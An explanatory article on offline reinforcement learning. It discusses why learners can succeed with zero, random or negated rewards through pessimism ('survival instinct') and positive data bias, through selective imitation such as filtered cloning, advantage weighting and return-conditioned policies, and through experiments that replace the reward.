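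Li and colleagues formalise this by calling an algorithm $R$-admissible if, with high probability, its policy $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as every covered policy under every reward function $\bar r$ that equals $\tilde r$ on the support and takes any values between $-R$ and 1 outside it. One of these functions gives a reward of $-R$ for every step outside the support. A policy that stays inside never receives this penalty, so a learner whose return is close to that policy's can rarely receive it either. For example, if all rewards in the data are zero and $R = 100$, a learner whose return is at most 1 lower than that policy's can spend at most 0.01 expected (discounted) steps outside the support.

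The proofs of admissibility cover ATAC, MOPO and several other algorithms, but not CQL or IQL, two of the most widely used offline methods. The proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions, and some apply to slightly altered versions of the algorithms.

### Positive data bias

Staying inside the data helps only if the policies that do so are good ones. Li and colleagues define this property relative to a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of data rewards, which need not include the true reward. A data distribution $\mu$ is $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased with respect to the class if, for all $\delta \ge 0$,

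$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi^{\dagger}_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \Big[ J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \Big] \;\le\; \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward, and $\Pi^{\dagger}_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ is the set of approximate solutions to the constrained problem, whose data return is within $\delta$ of the optimum and whose cost is at most $\delta$. Even for the most misleading reward in the class, the worst policy in this set loses at most about $\epsilon$ of true return compared with $\pi^*$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means a stronger bias, and at $\epsilon = 0$ the bias is infinite.

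Whether data are positively biased depends as much on the class of rewards as on the data themselves. If the class contains only the true reward, any data that cover the best policy are infinitely positively biased, because the constrained problem then has the right objective and its solution is optimal overall. If the class contains every reward between −1 and 1, including negated rewards, practically every policy that satisfies the constraint has to be good for the data to be positively biased.

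In the ten-decision task from the previous section, where the behaviour policy chose at random, all recordings have the same length and both actions have a recorded continuation at every decision. Every policy that sticks to those actions survives, including the one that chooses wrongly every time. The data are infinitely biased towards the true reward but have no useful bias with respect to the wider class, so a wrong reward ruins the result.

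### The main theorem

The theorem combines the survival instinct with positive data bias. It makes four assumptions:

- All data rewards in the class lie between −1 and 1.
- The data distribution is $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased with respect to the class.
- At least one policy never leaves the support.
- Breaking the constraint slightly brings only a slight gain. If $\kappa(\delta)$ is the most data reward that an approximate solution can gain over the exact one, it has to stay below some finite $K$ and shrink to zero with $\delta$. The data also have to cover the exact solution, with a finite concentrability constant.

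If the algorithm is $(K/\delta + 2)$-admissible, then for any data reward in the class, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\Pr\big(\hat\pi \text{ has left the support by step } t\big) \;\le\; \iota$$

where $\iota = \delta + \kappa(\delta)$ plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The top line bounds the loss of true return. The policy is nearly as good as the best one possible, up to $\epsilon$ and an error that becomes small with enough data and enough pessimism. The bottom line limits the policy's chance of leaving the support.

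Li and colleagues conclude from the bound on performance that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust". They borrow the term from the statistics of policy evaluation, where an estimate can be right if either of its two components is right. Here, the learner finds a near-optimal policy if the data reward is correct or if the data are positively biased. In both cases, the data must cover the best policy.

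The other bound has a corollary about safety. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, then the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the rewards. The data can come from people or programs that behaved unsafely, as long as an engineer deletes the unsafe states afterwards. The algorithm doesn't need labels for danger or a separate safety constraint.

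For long tasks, the safety bound is weaker than it sounds because it heavily discounts late failures. Hopper episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy certain to leave the support at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, to the sum. The theorem's version for fixed-length tasks avoids this problem because it bounds the undiscounted probability of leaving the support at any time during the episode.

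How pessimistic the algorithm must be depends on the rewards in the data. If they are all zero, no policy can gain by breaking the constraint, so $K = 0$ and the algorithm only has to be 2-admissible. For ATAC, this means letting the critic's values fall to $-2/(1-\gamma)$, the same floor that Li and colleagues used in practice. Misleading rewards can require a much lower floor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $K$ can be as high as 20, and for $\delta = 0.1$ the theorem then requires a floor of about −2,000 instead of −20.

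Delay is one reason for the difference. Suppose a path to a fall gives a reward of 1 per step for $k$ steps, while staying upright gives −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an outside value of −20, the path is worth $10 - 30 \times 0.9^k$, against −10 for staying upright. A fall three steps away is worth about −11.9, so staying upright is better, but a fall four steps away is worth about −9.7, so the learner chooses it. With practical settings, then, the learner can stay upright under a uniformly negative reward and still choose to fall under one that rewards the steps leading to a fall.

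### The grid world

Li and colleagues illustrate the theory on a five-by-five grid with walls, patches of lava and a key. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and has 20 steps. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for each step that does neither. Once it has reached the key, it can stay there without penalty.

The dataset contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent follows a single optimal route to the key, and in the other 400 it follows a single route into the lava. The experimenters cut an episode short if the agent touched lava or did not reach the key in time, so only the successful episodes run to full length.

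The clone takes the most frequent recorded action in each state, which leads it into the lava, and it scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, scores 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true rewards or zero, random or negated ones.

The final state of a successful episode has a value of 0 because the task is over. A cut-off episode ends in a state with no recorded action, so that state keeps its initial pessimistic value, which Li and colleagues set below the lowest return possible under the given rewards. With negated rewards, touching lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1. But the state after the lava has a value of −2 or lower, so the lava route has a lower total than the route to the key. The usual penalty for rarely seen actions isn't needed, since nothing in this grid happens by chance.

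This demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is, because Li and colleagues themselves built the length bias into the data. A fifth of the episodes were also perfect, so the learner only had to prefer the route that did not stop early, rather than discover a good one.

### Where positive bias comes from

Li and colleagues prove that three kinds of data have a positive bias.

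Data from an optimal policy are infinitely positively biased with respect to every reward between −1 and 1. The data contain only optimal actions in each state, so an agent that stays within the data can only act optimally. If the data come from a deterministic policy that is slightly worse than optimal, the learner falls short of optimal by at most about as much as that policy does, whichever of these rewards it is trained on.

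Length bias, where longer recordings are better ones, can arise even from poor policies. Two conditions are each sufficient for it. The first is that every recorded step earns a reward within $\epsilon'$ of the maximum, as when someone stops the recording as soon as things go badly. The loss is then at most about $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon' = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 10 out of a possible 100. The alternative is that every recorded action is within $\epsilon'$ of the best action in its long-run value, as when a supervisor steps in before anything irreversible happens. (The paper's statement of this condition has the subtraction the wrong way round, which would make it true of any data, but the proof uses the correct version.)

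People create this kind of bias unintentionally when they stop a robot before it breaks something, let only qualified staff treat patients, or end an attempt that has taken too long. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), attributed the effect directly to biases in how people usually collect data.

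For tasks of fixed length $H$, the simpler condition is that every recording that lasts to the end must earn within $H\epsilon'$ of the best possible return. Shorter recordings can be arbitrarily bad. This condition seems to be enough when a single policy made the data, but not when several did. Suppose two policies pass through the same middle state. One earns 0 before it and 1 after it, while the other earns 1 before and 0 after. Each full recording earns 1 and the best combination earns 2, so under the condition no surviving policy should fall more than 1 short of the best return. But stitching the two bad halves together gives a policy that stays inside the support throughout and earns 0. Without a useful reward, nothing steers the learner towards the good combination.

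How the dataset marks the end of an episode can create or remove the bias. In tasks with a goal, successful recordings are often shorter, because the agent finishes before time runs out. The bias is positive only if the goal is recorded as a state where the agent can stay forever. In the fixed-length version, Li and colleagues suggest adding an extra step that only agents at the goal can reach, or ending unsuccessful recordings one step early. Falls pose the opposite problem, because an agent can stay within the support by lying on the ground if the fall is marked as a proper final state. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the final step of each fall for their wrong-reward experiments.

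The remaining source is potential-based reward shaping, an established way of giving an agent hints. The designer assigns each state a potential $h(s)$, for example one that rises as the agent approaches the goal, and uses the reward

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

Along a trajectory the potentials cancel, as the state values did in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving the true return minus the potential of the starting state. That potential is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. If the data reward differs from such a shaped reward by at most $\epsilon_1$ on the support, the learner loses at most about $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\epsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is a loss of 1 out of a possible return of 10. Much larger reward errors outside the support do not change this bound.

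This result covers only rewards nearly equivalent to the true one, so unlike length bias, it cannot explain why the hopper learned from zero rewards. It also explains why offline learning can tolerate a reward that is right on the data and wrong elsewhere. An online agent can explore and may find the places where the reward is wrong.

### Good demonstrators and positive bias

Data can have a positive bias without coming from an expert. In the example with the fall, the behaviour policy went left 70% of the time and had a return of about 1.4 out of 10, yet the data have an infinite positive bias. They were useful because the recording stopped after each mistake.

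Conversely, an expert can remove the bias by occasionally making a mistake. Suppose neither action causes a fall and both lead back to the same state. The good action earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. An expert who chooses the good action 99% of the time has a return of 9.9, and so does a clone. But the data now include the bad action and what follows it, so an agent that always chooses it stays within the data's support. A learner trained on negated rewards will always choose the bad action and earn 0. If the rewards are all set to zero, the two actions tie.

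Here a clone is the safer choice, because it copies how often the expert did each thing. The constrained problem depends only on whether a pair can occur in the data, not on how often it does. Practical algorithms fall in between. For instance, if the dataset contains the good action 9,900 times and the bad one 100 times, a count-based penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ per step gives them values of about −0.1 and −1 when all the rewards are zero. The learner then favours the expert's usual choice, but only because the dataset is finite. As the dataset grows, the penalties shrink and the bad action's value approaches that of the good one.

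### Why wider coverage makes the reward matter more

Researchers usually recommend making offline data as varied as possible, because the learner can only find a good policy if the data cover it. The survival instinct complicates this advice.

We can add a third action, "stand still", to the example with the fall. It leads back to the same state and earns a true reward of 0, while going right still earns 1. The data now contain two ways of surviving. With the true reward, going right is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, so the learner goes right. With zero rewards, the two actions tie. With negated rewards, going right is worth −10 and standing still is worth 0, so the learner stands still forever. It avoids the fall, but its true return drops from 10 to 0.

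The more ways there are to stay inside the data, the more the reward affects which policy is learned. This helps when the reward is good, since the best policy that stays inside the data may be better than any in a narrower dataset, but it can hurt when the reward is poor. Li and colleagues conclude that someone without reliable rewards may do better with a narrow dataset of acceptable behaviour than with a broad one. They saw this pattern in the varied medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d, where training with wrong rewards generally gave worse results than training with true ones.

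This adds a prediction about the altered rewards: a gain that comes from caution should shrink as the data become more varied.

### Weak points of the argument

The definition of positive data bias comes close to assuming the conclusion. Data are positively biased if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem does well on the true reward. The theorem then follows in one step from a proof that a pessimistic learner nearly solves that problem. The general statement of length bias has the same weakness, since it assumes that policies that rarely leave the support are near-optimal.

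The theory still has content. It shows that ordinary pessimistic algorithms solve the constrained problem, and its more specific conditions, such as data from an optimal policy or recordings that stop when rewards drop, could be false of a given dataset. But the theorem alone does not establish whether a dataset has the bias. Li and colleagues state that hopper and walker2d satisfy the conditions for length bias, except in the medium-replay sets. Their plots show that longer episodes tend to have higher returns, which is weaker evidence than a measured value of $\epsilon'$.

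To put a number on the bias, they run an algorithm with zero, random and negated rewards, take the lowest of the three true returns, and compute

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\, 0\}}$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the estimated bias is 5. If the worst policy earns 50, it is 2, and if it earns 100 or more, it is infinite.

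The estimate of the bias is computed from the same good results under wrong rewards that the bias is meant to explain, so it gives the explanation little support. The estimate also depends on the algorithm, although the bias is supposed to be a property of the data. It is based on only three rewards, whereas the definition considers the worst in the whole class, so a more misleading reward might reveal a weaker bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to measure the bias without running an algorithm, and leave finding one to future work.

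They also concede that their analysis ignores how difficult it can be to find a policy that survives. In a table of states, a dead end is easy to identify because it has no recorded actions. A neural network has no such table, and it may give the last state before a fall a value similar to those of states in which the hopper recovered, because they may look much alike. The fall also affects the values of earlier states only through many updates, and the effect shrinks with each step back. In the example with negated rewards, falling is worth 9 less than staying upright when the fall is one step away, but only about 0.4 less when it is thirty steps away. Errors in the learned values can easily be larger than that.

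The theorem can explain why a policy trained on the wrong reward comes close to the best possible return, but not why some such policies on hopper beat the one trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues do not claim that offline reinforcement learning always works with wrong rewards. They note that they tested a limited number of algorithms and benchmarks, with no methods that learn a simulator from the data and no tasks in which the agent sees images.

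The survival instinct can also work against the user. Suppose that in the two-action example "left" completes a task successfully and the recording then stops. If the data do not mark the end as a goal, the learner treats success as it treated the fall. A correct reward of 1 for completing the task gives left a value of $1 - 18 = -17$, against 0 for going right, so the agent keeps going right and circles for ever. The reward for success would have to exceed 18 to change this, but rewards stop at 1. The claim of double robustness still holds, because it requires data that cover the best policy, and these data do not cover what happens after success. But the example shows why Li and colleagues warn that a correct reward may not be enough when the data lean the wrong way.

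Li and colleagues extend the warning to social biases. If doctors never offered a treatment to one group of patients, a pessimistic learner will avoid offering it to them because the data contain no examples of that choice, even if someone rewrites the rewards to favour treating groups equally. The same caution can also help, because a learner that avoids whatever is missing from the data can learn good behaviour without examples of bad behaviour, such as hateful text or harm to patients. Either way, much of the control over the result moves from the person who writes the reward to the person who collects the data. They therefore urge those who publish datasets to document how they collected and cleaned them.

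## Third explanation: imitating the better part of the data

A learner can also improve on its data with very little reinforcement learning, by copying the recorded attempts that went well. On this view, much of the improvement from offline methods comes from selective imitation. The learner still needs the reward, as in the first explanation, but only to decide which attempts to copy.

### Filtered cloning

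The simplest version is filtered cloning, which adds up the rewards in each trajectory, keeps the trajectories with the highest returns, and trains a policy on them by ordinary behaviour cloning.

In the ten-decision task, the behaviour policy chose at random and averaged 5. About 5.5% of its trajectories (56 of the 1,024 equally likely ones) score 8 or more. In these, 82% of the actions are right, so a clone that samples its actions in the recorded proportions averages 8.2. A clone that always takes the majority action scores 10, because the right action is in the majority at every decision. With only 200 recordings, about eleven score 8 or more, and a majority among eleven is occasionally wrong, so this clone averages about 9.9. That is still better than the best recorded trajectory, which usually scores 9.

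Filtering helps less on longer tasks. With thirty decisions, the best 5% of trajectories score 20 or more, and only 69% of their actions are right. A clone that samples actions in the same proportions averages 20.7 out of 30. A stricter filter would raise the proportion of right actions but leave fewer trajectories to learn from.

In *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) expect filtering to work when the dataset includes some complete trajectories that perform well, as recordings of an agent's training run usually do. They expect it to fail when the good behaviour is scattered across trajectories that are poor as a whole, a case that would require stitching.

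Filtering depends entirely on the rewards. If they are all zero, every trajectory ties and the filter keeps an arbitrary sample. If they are negated, the filter on hopper data would keep the runs that fell soonest, since those collected the fewest negative rewards. The survival instinct instead favours longer runs on the same data.

### Weighting single actions

Filtering a whole trajectory discards its good actions along with its bad ones. Advantage-weighted regression, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, judges each recorded action separately. The learner first fits a function that predicts the return from each state onwards. For every recorded action, it takes the return that followed and subtracts the prediction, which gives an estimate of the advantage. It then clones all the actions, with the weight

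$$w(s,a) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how selective the learner is. At a very high temperature, all the weights are close to 1 and the result is a plain clone. At a very low one, almost all the weight falls on the best recorded action in each state. In between, with accurate advantages and plenty of data, the new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its old probability times its weight.

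In the ten-decision task, the right action has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, so the right action's weight is $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as large. At $\lambda = 1$, the new policy chooses the right action 73% of the time and averages 7.3. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it averages 8.8, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ it averages 9.9. The probability of choosing the right action doesn't depend on the length of the task, which is an advantage over filtering.

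The weights are never negative, so the learner can ignore a bad action but can't push the policy away from it. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine count this as a weakness of all weighted and conditional cloning, because a value-based method can also use bad recordings to learn what to avoid.

### Return-conditioned policies

A third way to select good behaviour is to keep all the data and give the network the return as an input. During training, the network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. After training, the user supplies a high target return, and the network produces the actions that tended to precede such a return in the data.

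The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the type of neural network behind large language models. Its input includes past states, actions and rewards as well as the current state. The user sets a target return at the start, and each reward the agent receives is subtracted from it, so the network is always given the return still to be earned. *RvS* (2021) describes a simpler variant that uses the average reward per remaining step. It was important there to count the steps after an early termination as zero reward. Otherwise, a hopper that ran well for fifty steps and then fell could have as high an average as one that ran to the end.

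With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the resulting policy follows from Bayes' rule. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it as

$$\pi(a|s,g) = \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g|s,a)}{P_\beta(g|s)}$$

where $g$ is the target and $P_\beta$ refers to frequencies under the behaviour policy. So this too is a reweighted clone. An action gains probability if it led to the target return more often than the behaviour policy's actions in that state generally did. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for tasks with several kinds of return, where the user sets a target for each.

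If the user asks for a score of 9 in the ten-decision task, the policy makes the first decision correctly with probability 0.9. It then needs 8 from the remaining nine decisions if the first was right, or all nine if it was wrong, so it always ends with exactly 9. Asking for 10 would give a perfect score, but a dataset of 200 trajectories usually lacks a flawless one. A network might still learn to score 10 by extrapolating from lower-scoring trajectories, because the share of correct first actions rises linearly with the final score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues see this use of low-return trajectories as the main advantage over filtered cloning, which discards them.

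They also prove how close such a policy comes to its target. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the task lasts $H$ steps, the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most $\epsilon$, and at least a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories from each starting state reach the target. If the target is also updated consistently along the way, the policy's average return falls short of it by at most

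$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves the return the user asks for. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the bound is 12, above the highest possible return.

Even in a deterministic environment, the target return may be too rare in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task that begins with a choice between two branches. On the better branch, a useful action earns a reward of 1, but the behaviour policy takes it only a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, the useful action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. A return of 3 is then about sixteen times as likely on the worse branch, so a policy that aims for 3 usually goes there. The policy chooses the better branch only if its target is above $H/2$, where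 $H$ is the number of steps in the task. Finding a trajectory with such a return takes at least about $10^{H/2}$ recordings, or ten billion for a task of 20 steps. A learner that compares single actions needs far fewer, since both useful actions are common in the data.

### How a clone can exceed its source

Imitation can also outperform its source without selection by return, if the source's errors cancel out. If a behaviour policy makes the right choice 60% of the time at each of the ten decisions, it averages 6. A clone that samples its actions also averages 6, but one that always takes the most frequent action scores 10.

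*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in models trained to imitate a group of experts. In its simplest setting, every expert is equally likely to have labelled any example, and the model learns the average of their choices perfectly. If the model samples from what it has learned, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

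Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model put more probability on the choices it already considers most likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely choice, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that this vote beats a single expert who usually chooses well but sometimes picks at random. It also beats every member of a group in which each expert is perfect on one type of problem and guesses on the others, because on any given problem the guesses spread across all the options while the specialist's vote goes to the best one.

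Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of a game, one character at a time. The training data came from about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text included each game's result but no ratings, and training used no reward signal. To measure each model's strength, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

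At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached around 1500. At a temperature of 1, where a model samples moves in the learned proportions, they did not exceed their training data, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the lowest-rated model and compared its low-temperature moves with moves sampled at a temperature of 1 from the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of this came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

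Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to less variety in stronger players' errors. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames, because nearly every middlegame position is unique. Averaging also can't remove an error that most players share. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model finds solutions beyond human experts.

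Averaging doesn't use rewards, so unlike filtering it would still work if the rewards were replaced with noise. But it does little to explain the hopper results, because a plain clone that outputs its most likely action gets the same benefit, yet the policies trained on wrong rewards also beat the clone. The benefit to the clone is also uncertain on hopper. On the medium data, the clone in Cheng and colleagues' figures fell well short of the behaviour policy, while one in a later set of experiments scored much higher.

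### When a high return was luck

Selecting by return assumes that trajectories with high returns contain better actions, but those returns may be due only to luck. Suppose a task has one decision, between a safe action that returns 5 and a risky action that returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. A behaviour policy that picks each action half the time has an average return of 3.

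Every trajectory that scored 10 took the risky action. A clone trained on those trajectories always gambles and averages 1, which is worse than both the behaviour policy and a plain clone. More data would not help, because the filter removes all the gambles that failed. A more lenient filter that keeps every score of 5 or above does much better. About 91% of the trajectories it keeps took the safe action, so a clone that samples its actions averages about 4.6. But someone who knows only the returns cannot tell that the stricter filter is the harmful one.

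Advantage weighting can fail in the same way if it uses the return of each single trajectory. The exponential gives the rare 10 so much weight that, at any temperature below about 2.3, the learner takes the risky action more often than the safe one. At $\lambda = 1$ it takes the risky action 94% of the time. If it first estimates the average value of each action, the advantages are 2 for the safe action and −2 for the risky one, and at the same temperature it takes the safe action 98% of the time. IQL also learns action values before it clones.

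For return-conditioned policies, choosing the right target solves the problem in this example, because a policy conditioned on a return of 5 always takes the safe option. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where no target works. One action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the behaviour policy takes the better action only 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each action then accounts for half of the successes in the data, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes each action half the time and averages 0.5. This beats the behaviour policy's average of 0.18 but is well short of the 0.9 from always taking the better action.

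Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem with trained networks. In their gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives 1 about half the time but averages −2.5, and a third is riskier. Trained on 100,000 steps of random choices, the Decision Transformer averaged at best −0.02, while CQL reached the maximum of 1. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned policy did no better with five million steps than with 5% of them.

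Their theorem shows that the targets a policy can reliably achieve are those that carry no information about how chance events turned out beyond what the agent's history already shows. In the gamble, the average return of everyone who gambled meets this condition, but a return of 10 does not, because it reveals that the gamble was won.

Their method, ESPER, therefore replaces each trajectory's return with an average. One network sorts the trajectories into groups, and a second predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group. The first network's training penalises any grouping that helps the second make its predictions, so the groups reflect what the agent did instead of how lucky it was. The policy then uses a group's average return as its target. In the example with the safe action, the groups would have averages of 5 and 1, and aiming for the higher one gives the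 safe choice. ESPER scored 1 on the gambling task, and on 2048 it scored 0.81 against 0.57 for the Decision Transformer. These are the best results over a range of targets, from three training runs. ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues note that this kind of training can be sensitive to its settings.

This weakness is hard to see on the usual benchmarks, because the simulated runners respond to the same action in the same state identically, or nearly so, and a high return therefore comes mostly from good actions rather than luck. Selective imitation is thus a more plausible explanation of gains on D4RL than of gains in a hospital, where patients in the same recorded state may respond differently to the same treatment.

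### Datasets with few good trajectories

Selection might also help offline algorithms that go beyond cloning. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, argue that these algorithms do not select enough on their own. Most of them stay close to the behaviour policy or guarantee only that they will perform no worse than it. If 95% of the recorded actions are random, the cloning term in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards random behaviour, even where an expert recorded a better action. The guarantee is also of little use in this case, because random behaviour is easy to match.

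To measure how much a dataset has to offer beyond its average, Hong and colleagues use the positive-sided variance of the returns $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(G - \mathbb{E}[G],\, 0\big)^2\Big]$$

Unlike ordinary variance, positive-sided variance includes only returns above the average. Suppose a novice always scores 0 and an expert always scores 1. A dataset with 10% expert trajectories and one with 90% have the same ordinary variance, 0.09. Their positive-sided variances are 0.081 and 0.009. The second is lower because that dataset's average is close to the best return. Positive-sided variance is highest when a third of the trajectories come from the expert.

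Their remedy leaves the algorithm alone and changes how often it sees each trajectory. They rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1 and give trajectory $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\lambda)}$$

This weight has the same form as the one in advantage-weighted regression, but applies to whole trajectories. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used for IQL and TD3+BC, a trajectory with the highest return gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with the lowest. If 1% of the trajectories score 1 and the rest score 0, the good ones receive more than 99% of the weight. In effect, the algorithm trains on data from a much better behaviour policy. A second version first subtracts the return predicted from the starting state, so that an easy start doesn't raise a trajectory's weight.

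Hong and colleagues mixed small amounts of expert or medium data into random data and trained each method five times. Some of the normalized scores for clones, including two ordinary D4RL datasets for comparison, were these:

| Dataset | Plain clone | Best 10% of trajectories | Weighted by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, 1% expert | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| hopper, 5% expert | 4 | 5 | 87 |
| walker2d, 10% expert | 3 | 1 | 106 |
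| halfcheetah, 10% expert | 2 | 77 | 76 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 27 | 63 | 67 |
| hopper, medium | 52 | 58 | 54 |

The fixed filter worked on halfcheetah but not on walker2d, probably because of trajectory length. A random walker falls almost at once, while an expert keeps going, so an expert can supply a tenth of the steps in well under a tenth of the trajectories. The best 10% of trajectories would then still be mostly random ones. Exponential weighting does not require choosing a percentage.

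CQL, IQL and TD3+BC improved as well. When 5% to 10% of the mixture was good data, the weighted versions performed about as well as the same algorithms trained on expert data alone. Among datasets with similar average returns, the gains were larger where the positive-sided variance was higher. On 30 ordinary D4RL datasets, weighting made little difference to the three offline algorithms, but it made the clone competitive with them. This supports the view that selection accounts for much of their lead over a plain clone. It doesn't account for all of it, since the offline algorithms still performed better when both used the weights.

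The method has the same weakness as other forms of selection by return. Its theory assumes a deterministic environment, and Hong and colleagues show why with an example in which a filter prefers a coin flip worth 0.5 on average to a guaranteed 0.6. Weighting still helped CQL on three simple control tasks where a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. Those tasks are a mild test, because occasional random actions seldom turn a bad policy's run into one of the best in the dataset.

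## Whether the reward is needed: experiments that replace it

An experimenter can measure how much a learner depends on the reward by overwriting it and training again on the same states and actions. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) did this in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* while developing a method that learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded clips. To show that the method worked, they needed data where a bad reward leads to a bad policy, so they checked which D4RL datasets meet that condition.

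### Zero and constant rewards

They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and trained several offline algorithms on the result. The table gives some of their figures for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the weighted form of cloning. Each figure is a raw return, not a normalized score, averaged over three training runs. The journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), gives the same figures.

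| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| halfcheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| ball in a small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| ball in a medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
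| merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

On the medium and medium-replay data for the two runners, replacing the rewards with zeros reduced AWR's return by only 5% to 16%. With zero rewards, every advantage is zero, so AWR gives every recorded action the same weight and is equivalent to behaviour cloning. The small loss therefore means that AWR gained little from the true reward on these datasets, and no result in the zero-reward column outperforms cloning.

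If episodes end at different times, a positive constant reward gives longer episodes a higher return, and AWR then puts more weight on their actions. Shin and colleagues point out that the end of an episode leaks information about the task in this way. Their results are consistent with this. The constant reward did better than zeros on all five hopper datasets, while neither was consistently better on halfcheetah, where every episode has the same length.

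They also conclude that expert data need no reward, because a trivial one often leads to expert performance. The AWR figures support this only weakly. With the true reward, AWR scored 468 when trained on expert halfcheetah data and 4,096 when trained on medium data, so it had already failed to learn from the expert data, and a worse reward could hardly lower its score further.

In the mazes, by contrast, the recordings show a ball rolling between randomly chosen places, while the true reward depends on its distance from one particular place that nothing else in the data identifies. With zero rewards, AWR did barely better than a random policy in the small maze and worse than one in the medium maze.

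A little information about the reward was enough to repair this. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is AWR with the true reward, zero rewards come to about 10 in the small maze. With a reward learned from at most 15 comparisons between clips, AWR reached 93.5 there and 86.4 in the medium maze. (In this test a program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip with the higher true return.)

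Shin and colleagues also trained policies for different tasks on a single dataset. They recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long, and trained one policy to balance the pole and two to swing it round in opposite directions. The pole stayed balanced for 23 steps per run in the data and for 111 under the learned policy. Clockwise swinging rose from 71 steps to 128, and counter-clockwise swinging from 72 to 190. All three policies were trained on the same recordings, so only the reward can explain why they behave differently.

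### Zero, random and negated rewards

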